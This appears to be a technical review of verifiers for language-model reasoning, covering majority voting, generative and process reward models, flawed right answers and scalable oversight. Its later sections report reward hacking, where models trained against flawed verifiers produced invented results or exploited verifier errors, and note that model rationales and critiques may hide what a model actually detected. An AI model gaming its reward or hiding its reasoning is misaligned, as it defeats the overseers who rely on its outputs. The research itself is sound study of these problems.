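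The number of solutions also grew faster than the number of checks per solution for the other two models. The exponents were 0.75 and 0.32 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.69 and 0.43 for Llama-3.3-70B. Both pairs add up to more than 1, which cannot continue at large budgets because the total number of checks, S × V, cannot keep growing faster than the available computation. The formulas are therefore best read as rules of thumb for the range tested. Putting solutions ahead of checks still makes sense, because Pass@k limits what any verifier can achieve.

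### Cheaper ways to check

Most of the computation in these experiments went into writing rationales, which a scalar verifier does not do. In October 2025, *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* responded directly to Singhi and colleagues by testing a 1.5-billion-parameter scalar verifier on solutions from a 32-billion-parameter generator.

On mathematics, the scalar verifier used alone was less accurate than majority voting. On AIME 2025, a single solution was right 51.9% of the time. With 32 solutions, majority voting raised accuracy to 66.6%. Best-of-32, which picks the solution the verifier scores highest, reached only 60.8%, because a larger pool is more likely to include a wrong solution with a very high score. Combining the scores with the votes raised accuracy to 69.1%. On GPQA, the combination reached 65.6%, compared with 63.5% for voting.

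The combined method groups solutions by final answer and gives each answer a the value

mean verifier score − 0.5 × ln N / (n + 1),

where N is the number of solutions and n is the number that reached this answer. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that one of 32 solutions gives an answer nobody else reached, with a score of 0.95. Its penalty is 0.87, which leaves 0.08. An answer shared by 15 solutions with a mean score of 0.60 loses only 0.11 and wins with 0.49. Best-of-N would have picked the lone solution.

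Scoring all 32 solutions with the scalar verifier added 2% to the computation. On one H100 GPU, scoring took 1.7 seconds, after 24 minutes of generation. Heimdall, a generative verifier built from the same 32-billion-parameter model as the generator, took 57 minutes to check each solution twice. Heimdall's verdicts were also combined with votes. With two checks per solution, the scalar method did better until the total budget exceeded the computation needed to generate about 35 solutions, and Heimdall did better above that. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) uses even smaller verifiers, with only 19 million parameters, whose computation is negligible next to the generator's.

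Computation can also go toward a longer first attempt. In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) gave Qwen3-4B up to 4,096 tokens per problem, then asked it to check and repair its answer if a small controller predicted that doing so would help. On 500 MATH problems, this raised accuracy from 59.0% to 76.3%, using an average of 7,104 tokens. Doubling the initial limit without any checking reached 76.0% with 5,124 tokens. Many of the original failures were attempts that had hit the token limit, so much of the apparent benefit of checking came from the extra tokens.

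Checking can also make results worse when the model is free to change its answer. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, checking every answer lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%, because the model changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

Some systems may decline to answer, so the relevant measure for them is how often an accepted answer is right. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) compared a verifier of this kind with voting by Qwen3-14B, where voting accepted an answer only if enough samples agreed. The verifier generated about as many tokens per problem as eight solutions, or 19 if the text it read is also counted. It accepted 105 answers over three runs, of which 92 (88%) were right. Eight-sample voting accepted 35, of which 29 (83%) were right. With so few answers, chance could easily produce a gap of this size.

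### RL^V: one model that solves and verifies

Reinforcement learning on problems with known answers produces many solutions already marked right or wrong. In *Putting the Value Back in RL*, Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025) used these solutions to train the generator as its own verifier, a method they call RL^V. Hosseini conceived the project with Rishabh Agarwal and served as an advisor, while Kusha Sareen led the work and ran almost all of the experiments.

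The title refers to the value network, a second model that PPO trains to predict the reward a solution will earn. It can double as a verifier. Newer algorithms such as GRPO save memory by dropping it, and estimate how good a solution is by comparing its reward with those of other solutions to the same problem. RL^V restores a verifier without adding a second model. Its training objective is

J = J_RL + w × J_verify.

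J_RL is the usual reinforcement learning objective. J_verify applies the objective of GenRM's basic version to the model's own recent solutions. This version doesn't use rationales, so a check needs only one generated token. The weight w sets the importance of verification. At test time, each solution's vote in majority voting is weighted by the probability the model assigns to "Yes".

With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH, RL^V matched the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning with 8 to 32 times less test-time computation. The baseline model judged its own solutions without being trained to do so, so the saving reflects the value of training the verifier. Singhi and colleagues found an 8-fold disadvantage, but they studied written rationales and compared them with voting, so the two results don't conflict. Sareen and colleagues also used a trained RL^V verifier to score solutions from the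 original Qwen model, where it beat majority voting by 5%.

RL^V was better at both verifying and solving than scalar alternatives, which attach a separate output layer to the generator and train it by classification or regression. Although RL^V uses one model for both tasks, it was about as accurate as a separate verifier trained on data from the same run.

The choice of algorithm mattered more. Under GRPO, increasing the weight w raised verifier accuracy from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to about 80%, but solving accuracy fell from about 54% to 35%. Under Leave-One-Out PPO, a similar algorithm, verifier accuracy rose by the same amount, and solving accuracy peaked when w was about 1. A developer adopting RL^V would need to tune w for their algorithm and monitor both accuracies.

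Later work suggests that the conflict is avoidable. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that models trained only to check their own solutions became about as good at solving as models trained only to solve, and wrote shorter solutions. Training to solve did not improve checking in the same way. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026), which Sareen co-wrote, kept joint training but had the model compare two solutions instead of judging one. With several solutions per problem, this improved results by 7–9% over both ordinary reinforcement learning and joint training in which the model judged solutions one at a time.

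### Tasks where voting is impossible

Majority voting could not be used on V-STaR's code tasks, and for the same reason it cannot be used to choose between two proofs or two runs of an agent (a model that carries out a task through a series of actions). The result that voting takes less computation does not apply to these tasks, where gaining from repeated attempts requires some form of verification.

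For code, Singh and colleagues found that comparing solutions in pairs worked better than scoring each one separately with the same number of model calls. A model that sees one solution at a time tends to give high scores to plausible wrong ones, and its scores can't be reliably compared across solutions. However, the model must read two solutions for each comparison, so the same number of calls does not mean the same amount of computation.

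*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied pairwise comparison to agents without training a verifier. An existing model reads two runs and rates each on a 20-point scale. The method then averages the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, much as GenRM uses the probability of "Yes". Suppose the model gives one run a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and the other a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4. The most likely rating is 5 for both, but the averages are 4.6 and 4.9. On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, using only the most likely rating produced ties in 27% of comparisons, while using the averages produced none.

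When Gemini 2.5 Flash was the verifier and chose among five runs by GPT-5.5, accuracy on Terminal-Bench V2 rose from 83.1% to 86.5%, a record at the time. A perfect verifier would have reached 92.1%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the verifier chose among one run from each of three models. The three models averaged 76.1%, the selected runs scored 78.2%, and a perfect verifier would have scored 84.4%. On MedAgentBench, a set of medical-record tasks, selection raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 70.2% to 73.3%.

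The verifier therefore captured 38% of the possible improvement on Terminal-Bench and 25% on SWE-Bench. The gains are also small in absolute terms, and the Terminal-Bench increase is only three tasks. On SWE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of the three models, scored 76.8% alone, so running all three and checking their work solved about seven more issues than using Opus once.

The standard setup evaluates each pair of runs 24 times, eight times on each of three criteria. To reduce the number of pairs, Kwok and colleagues first compare each run with two others and then compare the rest only with the leaders. They tested this on 20 runs per Terminal-Bench task from a weaker setup, where a single run succeeded 52.6% of the time. The version with the fewest comparisons made 2,570 across the benchmark and reached 65.8%, while comparing every pair took 13,111 and reached 67.4%. About a fifth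 of the comparisons produced nearly 90% of the gain, and the computation saved could go toward more runs or a stronger generator.

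## Right answers from flawed reasoning, step-by-step checking and human oversight

Nearly every accuracy figure so far counts a solution as correct if its final answer matches the reference or its program passes the tests. A solution can meet that standard with bad reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) give the example of a man who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. Asked how many masks he uses every two days, the model correctly calculates that he uses six a day, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubles six to get the right answer, 12.

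### How outcome labels hide the flaw

An outcome label marks a solution as correct if its final answer is right, even when the reasoning is flawed. V-STaR therefore trains both its generator and its verifier on such solutions as good examples, and GenRM learns to answer "Yes" to them. GenRM's majority filter removes some of these cases. But when most rationales for a solution miss the flaw, the filter keeps those rationales and drops any that identify it, because their "No" contradicts the label.

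Best-of-N repeats the mistake at test time. Suppose a verifier judges 100 solutions with right answers, 20 of which have flawed reasoning. If it accepts all 100, a benchmark based on final answers gives it a perfect score. A stricter verifier that rejected the 20 flawed solutions would score only 80%. Such a benchmark can't detect the flawed reasoning and may favor the worse verifier. GenRM's published examples don't show whether it catches flawed reasoning behind a right answer, because the solutions in them all have wrong final answers.

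### How common flawed right answers are

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first careful measurement of how often right answers come from flawed reasoning. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in several ways, including STaR's loop. For each method, people read solutions with right answers to 200 problems and marked the first major mistake in each, if any.

| Generator's training | How it chose among 96 samples | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers |
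|---|---|---|---|
| STaR's loop | Majority voting | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| STaR's loop | Verifier trained on outcome labels | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Verifier trained on outcome labels | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Verifier trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The second row is the closest to V-STaR. Its 12.4% figure is uncertain, since it would be 2.1% if both raters had to agree on a mistake and 22.8% if one rater's judgment were enough.

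The table also shows that verifiers trained on outcome labels reduced flawed reasoning as well as wrong answers. Their judgments of individual steps matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels they were trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for a model than working out the final answer. They warn that this may hold only where a mistake rarely leads to the right answer.

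Solutions that reach the right answer are more likely to contain flawed reasoning as problems get harder. In *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark in which people marked the first error, if any, in each solution, 3.5% of solutions with right answers on GSM8K contained a flawed step. The share was 18.8% on MATH, and it rose to 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, which are both sets of olympiad-level problems.

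Models trained by reinforcement learning on final answers show the same problem. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students read solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to 146 competition problems. The models got 117 answers right, but the reasoning was sound in only 58 of those. None of the 13 right answers to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad had sound reasoning. The standard was strict, since assuming that a pattern seen in a few cases continues counted as a flaw even though these problems asked only for an answer.

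Outside competition mathematics, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, collected responses to 2,500 science, mathematics and engineering problems and found that 16.98% were flawed right answers. In one example, a model uses the formula for a circle's circumference to find the area of a circle of radius 2 and still gets the right number, 4π. The team then built a benchmark of 2,530 responses that are hard to judge, which 18 experts labeled. Four specialized verifiers each caught between 4.66% and 11.89% of the flawed right answers in the benchmark. The best of the eight verifiers tested on this subset, the general-purpose model GPT-OSS-120B, caught 45.92%.

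### Rewarding sound reasoning

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model reached right answers through bad reasoning. The most common flaw was ignoring a condition, such as dividing by x without checking that x is not zero. Others included generalizing from a few cases and getting the right number by coincidence, as when canceling the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4. The "miracle steps" in the title are jumps to the right answer with no derivation.

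To find out where miracle steps come from, the researchers made the model answer without reasoning and listed its 64 most likely answers. The list included the right answer for 83% of the problems where the model had used a miracle step, compared with 63% of those where its reasoning had other flaws. This suggests that the model had memorized some answers, though the evidence is only a correlation.

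Mang and colleagues replaced the answer-based reward with scores from a small model. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and they trained the small model to score solutions against it from 0 to 10. Training with this reward cut miracle steps by 71%, from 175 to 50. On AIME 2024, the chance of finding at least one right answer with sound reasoning in 1,024 samples rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, or from about 8 of the 30 problems to 19. Minor errors that didn't affect the answer became more common, which they attribute to longer derivations. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged which solutions were sound. Its judgments agreed well with those of human experts, but the same model helped define the reward and measure its success.

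Wang and colleagues tried a simpler change. GPT-OSS-120B gave a reward only if both the answer and the derivation were sound, while a control run rewarded any right answer. The stricter reward raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 37.1% to 41.7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 43.2% to 47.1% for a 14-billion-parameter one. But the larger model's score on SuperGPQA, a broad test of graduate-level knowledge, fell from 41.3% to 31.6%. These benchmarks check final answers, so the gains don't show that the models' reasoning became sound.

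Wang and colleagues also report that a verifier's accuracy on their benchmark closely predicted how well it worked as a reward, whereas Gupta and Joshi's review found accuracy before training to be a poor predictor. The two findings may be compatible. Wang and colleagues' correlation comes from only five verifiers of very different ability, and a benchmark can separate strong verifiers from weak ones but still fail to rank similar ones.

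### What systematic mistakes do to training

A verifier that errs at random mostly slows reinforcement learning down. But outcome labels approve right answers with flawed reasoning every time, so the generator can learn to produce more of them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested consistent errors of this kind in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using sums of decimal numbers, where they could check every answer exactly. With an accurate verifier, their two models improved from about 20% to 90% accuracy.

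Wrongly rejecting right answers did little lasting harm. Even when the verifier rejected everything written in English, one model switched to Chinese and kept improving. Wrongly accepting answers did more harm. When the verifier accepted answers that were only close, it soon approved almost everything, so the models had little left to learn from and accuracy stalled. Accuracy also stalled when the verifier accepted any output containing the word "Certainly". When the word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero because the model learned to write code-like text followed by an invented result.

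The difference depends on whether the rewarded habit goes along with good work. Egashira and colleagues measure this for a pattern t as

C(t) = average of A*(y) over all outputs y that contain t,

where A*(y) is how far an output's true reward lies above or below the average for its problem, in standard deviations. Common patterns with a positive C tended to cause a plateau and common patterns with a negative C a collapse. The verifier's overall error rate was a poor guide. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer meant fewer errors at the start but led to worse results than accepting them on both sides.

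Checking with the accurate verifier at every tenth training step largely prevented the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required a check at every second step. The experiments judged only answers, so applying these results to flawed reasoning is an inference. If a program checks the final answer, only that answer has to be right, so the generator's accuracy can keep rising while its reasoning stays poor. The generator can also learn to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepts if a learned verifier supplies the whole reward.

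Answer-checking programs make systematic errors too. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four common configurations. One allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer when the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

### Process reward models

Training a process reward model, which judges a solution step by step, requires labels for individual steps. For the best-known early study, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI paid people to mark steps in solutions to MATH problems as positive, negative or neutral, which produced 800,000 labels across 75,000 solutions. To make the most of the labelers' time, the team mainly showed them solutions with wrong answers that the current reward model rated highly.

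A solution's score is the product of its steps' probabilities of being correct. A solution with six steps at 0.95 each scores 0.74. If one of those steps drops to 0.30, the score falls to 0.23, even though the other five are still at 0.95.

The process reward model solved 78.2% of 500 MATH problems by choosing among many sampled solutions to each. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a verifier trained on outcome labels and 61.3% for majority voting. The two verifiers had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled comparison in which the large process reward model labeled identical data for smaller verifiers. Step labels worked best, and the large model's whole-solution labels worked better than labels from checking final answers. The team attributes the second result to the large model's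 better handling of solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. This is the most direct evidence that labeling solutions by their final answers, as V-STaR and GenRM do, makes verifiers worse.

Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) estimated them in *Math-Shepherd* by having a model finish the solution eight times from each step. A step counts as good if any attempt reaches the right answer. Training with this reward raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% for a reward based on outcomes.

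The method needs 80 completions to label a ten-step solution, eight per step, and its labels can be badly wrong. If a model recovers from a particular mistake 20% of the time, at least one of eight attempts will recover with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, so the method will usually label the mistake as good. The labels also depend on final answers, so a completion that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning counts as evidence that the step is good.

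Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba measured the consequences in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on step labels from three sources, then tested each version by Best-of-8 on seven benchmarks and by how well it found the first error on ProcessBench. The ProcessBench score combines accuracy on flawed solutions and on fully correct ones.

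| Source of step labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 accuracy | Error-finding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight completions per step | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Another model's judgment | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the sources in opposite orders. The Best-of-8 scores differ by only one point, while the error-finding scores differ by 16 points. All the Best-of-8 scores are below the 66.2% achieved by majority voting. A developer who looked only at Best-of-8 would have chosen the verifier that was worst at finding errors. Several other public process reward models gave the last step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually states the answer, so these models were behaving much like outcome verifiers.

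To fix this, the team kept only the training examples where the completions and another model agreed on where the error was, which left about 40% of the data. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model scored 67.6% on Best-of-8 and 73.5 on error finding. It also caught 53.9% of the flawed right answers on ProcessBench, while every earlier public model the team tested caught less than half.

*VeriGate* (2026) warns that a generator trained directly against a process reward model can exploit that model's errors. Step labels make the feedback more detailed, but the reward model can still be wrong in consistent ways.

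### Written reasoning combined with step checks

GenRM writes out its reasoning but learns from outcome labels, while most process reward models learn from step labels but output only numbers. GenPRM, a 2025 method described in *PRO-Step* (2026), combines the two approaches by writing a rationale before it labels each step. Results on ProcessBench give good reason to expect this to help. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, scored 87.9 with no special training, compared with 78.3 for the Alibaba team's largest process reward model.

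DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025) applied written checking to proofs, which have no final answer to compare. Its verifier, trained on human experts' scores, lists the problems in a proof and then scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. A verifier trained only to match the score could do so while listing problems that don't exist, so DeepSeek trained a second model to check whether the listed problems were real. This check addresses a gap in GenRM's training, which filtered rationales by their verdicts without checking whether their criticisms were true. The verifier then supplied the reward for a proof generator, which also learned to assess its own proofs. With a large amount of test-time computation, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition.

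*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tests step-by-step checking on research proofs, which are a harder test. Its agent expands each step of a proof, records every outside theorem the step relies on, and accepts the proof only if every step passes. Using a version of GPT-5.4, the agent rejected all 10 flawed proofs and accepted 8 of 11 valid ones. The same model reading sentence by sentence, without these records, rejected 9 of the flawed proofs and accepted 9 of the valid ones, so both methods judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly. The agent rejected valid proofs mostly because they relied on conventions that specialists leave unstated.

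Formal proof checkers such as Lean check every step without a learned judge, but only where the claim can be formalized.

### Whether verifiers can help people oversee AI

Scalable oversight means finding ways for people to supervise AI work they cannot fully check themselves. Verifiers could help in two ways. People could label work they understand and rely on the verifier to extend their judgment to harder work, or the verifier could point out errors for people to confirm.

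Zhiqing Sun and colleagues (2024) tested the first idea in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. They trained verifiers on the three easier levels of MATH and used them to judge solutions to the two hardest levels, which improved the generator's results there. GenRM's transfer from grade-school problems to MATH and the Alibaba team's results also support the idea. The Alibaba model trained on labels that people had written only for MATH scored 44.3 at finding errors on the much harder Omni-MATH, compared with 19.8 for training on labels from completions. However, 44.3 is still low, and far below the same model's 62.6 on MATH.

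Experiments support the idea that model-written critiques can help people check a model's output. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (William Saunders and colleagues, 2022) found that such critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) found that a trained critic model caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did, but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false reports.

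Hosseini's papers provide less support for oversight than these studies do. All of their tests had known answers or test cases, so researchers could tell when a verifier was wrong, but oversight matters most where nobody can tell. Hosseini and his coauthors also did not test whether reading a rationale helps a person judge better, which Saunders and McAleese measured.

A rationale may not be the real basis for a verdict, either. Uesato and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning need not reflect its internal reasoning. In GenRM's songwriter example, the verdict was right even though the rationale also called a correct step wrong. Saunders and colleagues similarly found that even large models may detect flaws that they leave out of their critiques.

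How much this matters depends on what people need to check. A written proof is sound or unsound regardless of how the model found it, so a verifier can check the proof even if the model's thinking is hidden. When an agent takes actions, people may also need to know why it chose them, and an explanation written afterward cannot establish that. Uesato and colleagues expected outcome labels to work better in mathematics than elsewhere, because bad mathematical reasoning usually leads to wrong answers. An assistant rewarded for user satisfaction, by contrast, might score higher by manipulating its users. Uesato and colleagues argue that judging each action separately would reduce that incentive, because the assistant would get no reward for an action's effect on later ratings. People would still need to understand each action well enough to judge it.
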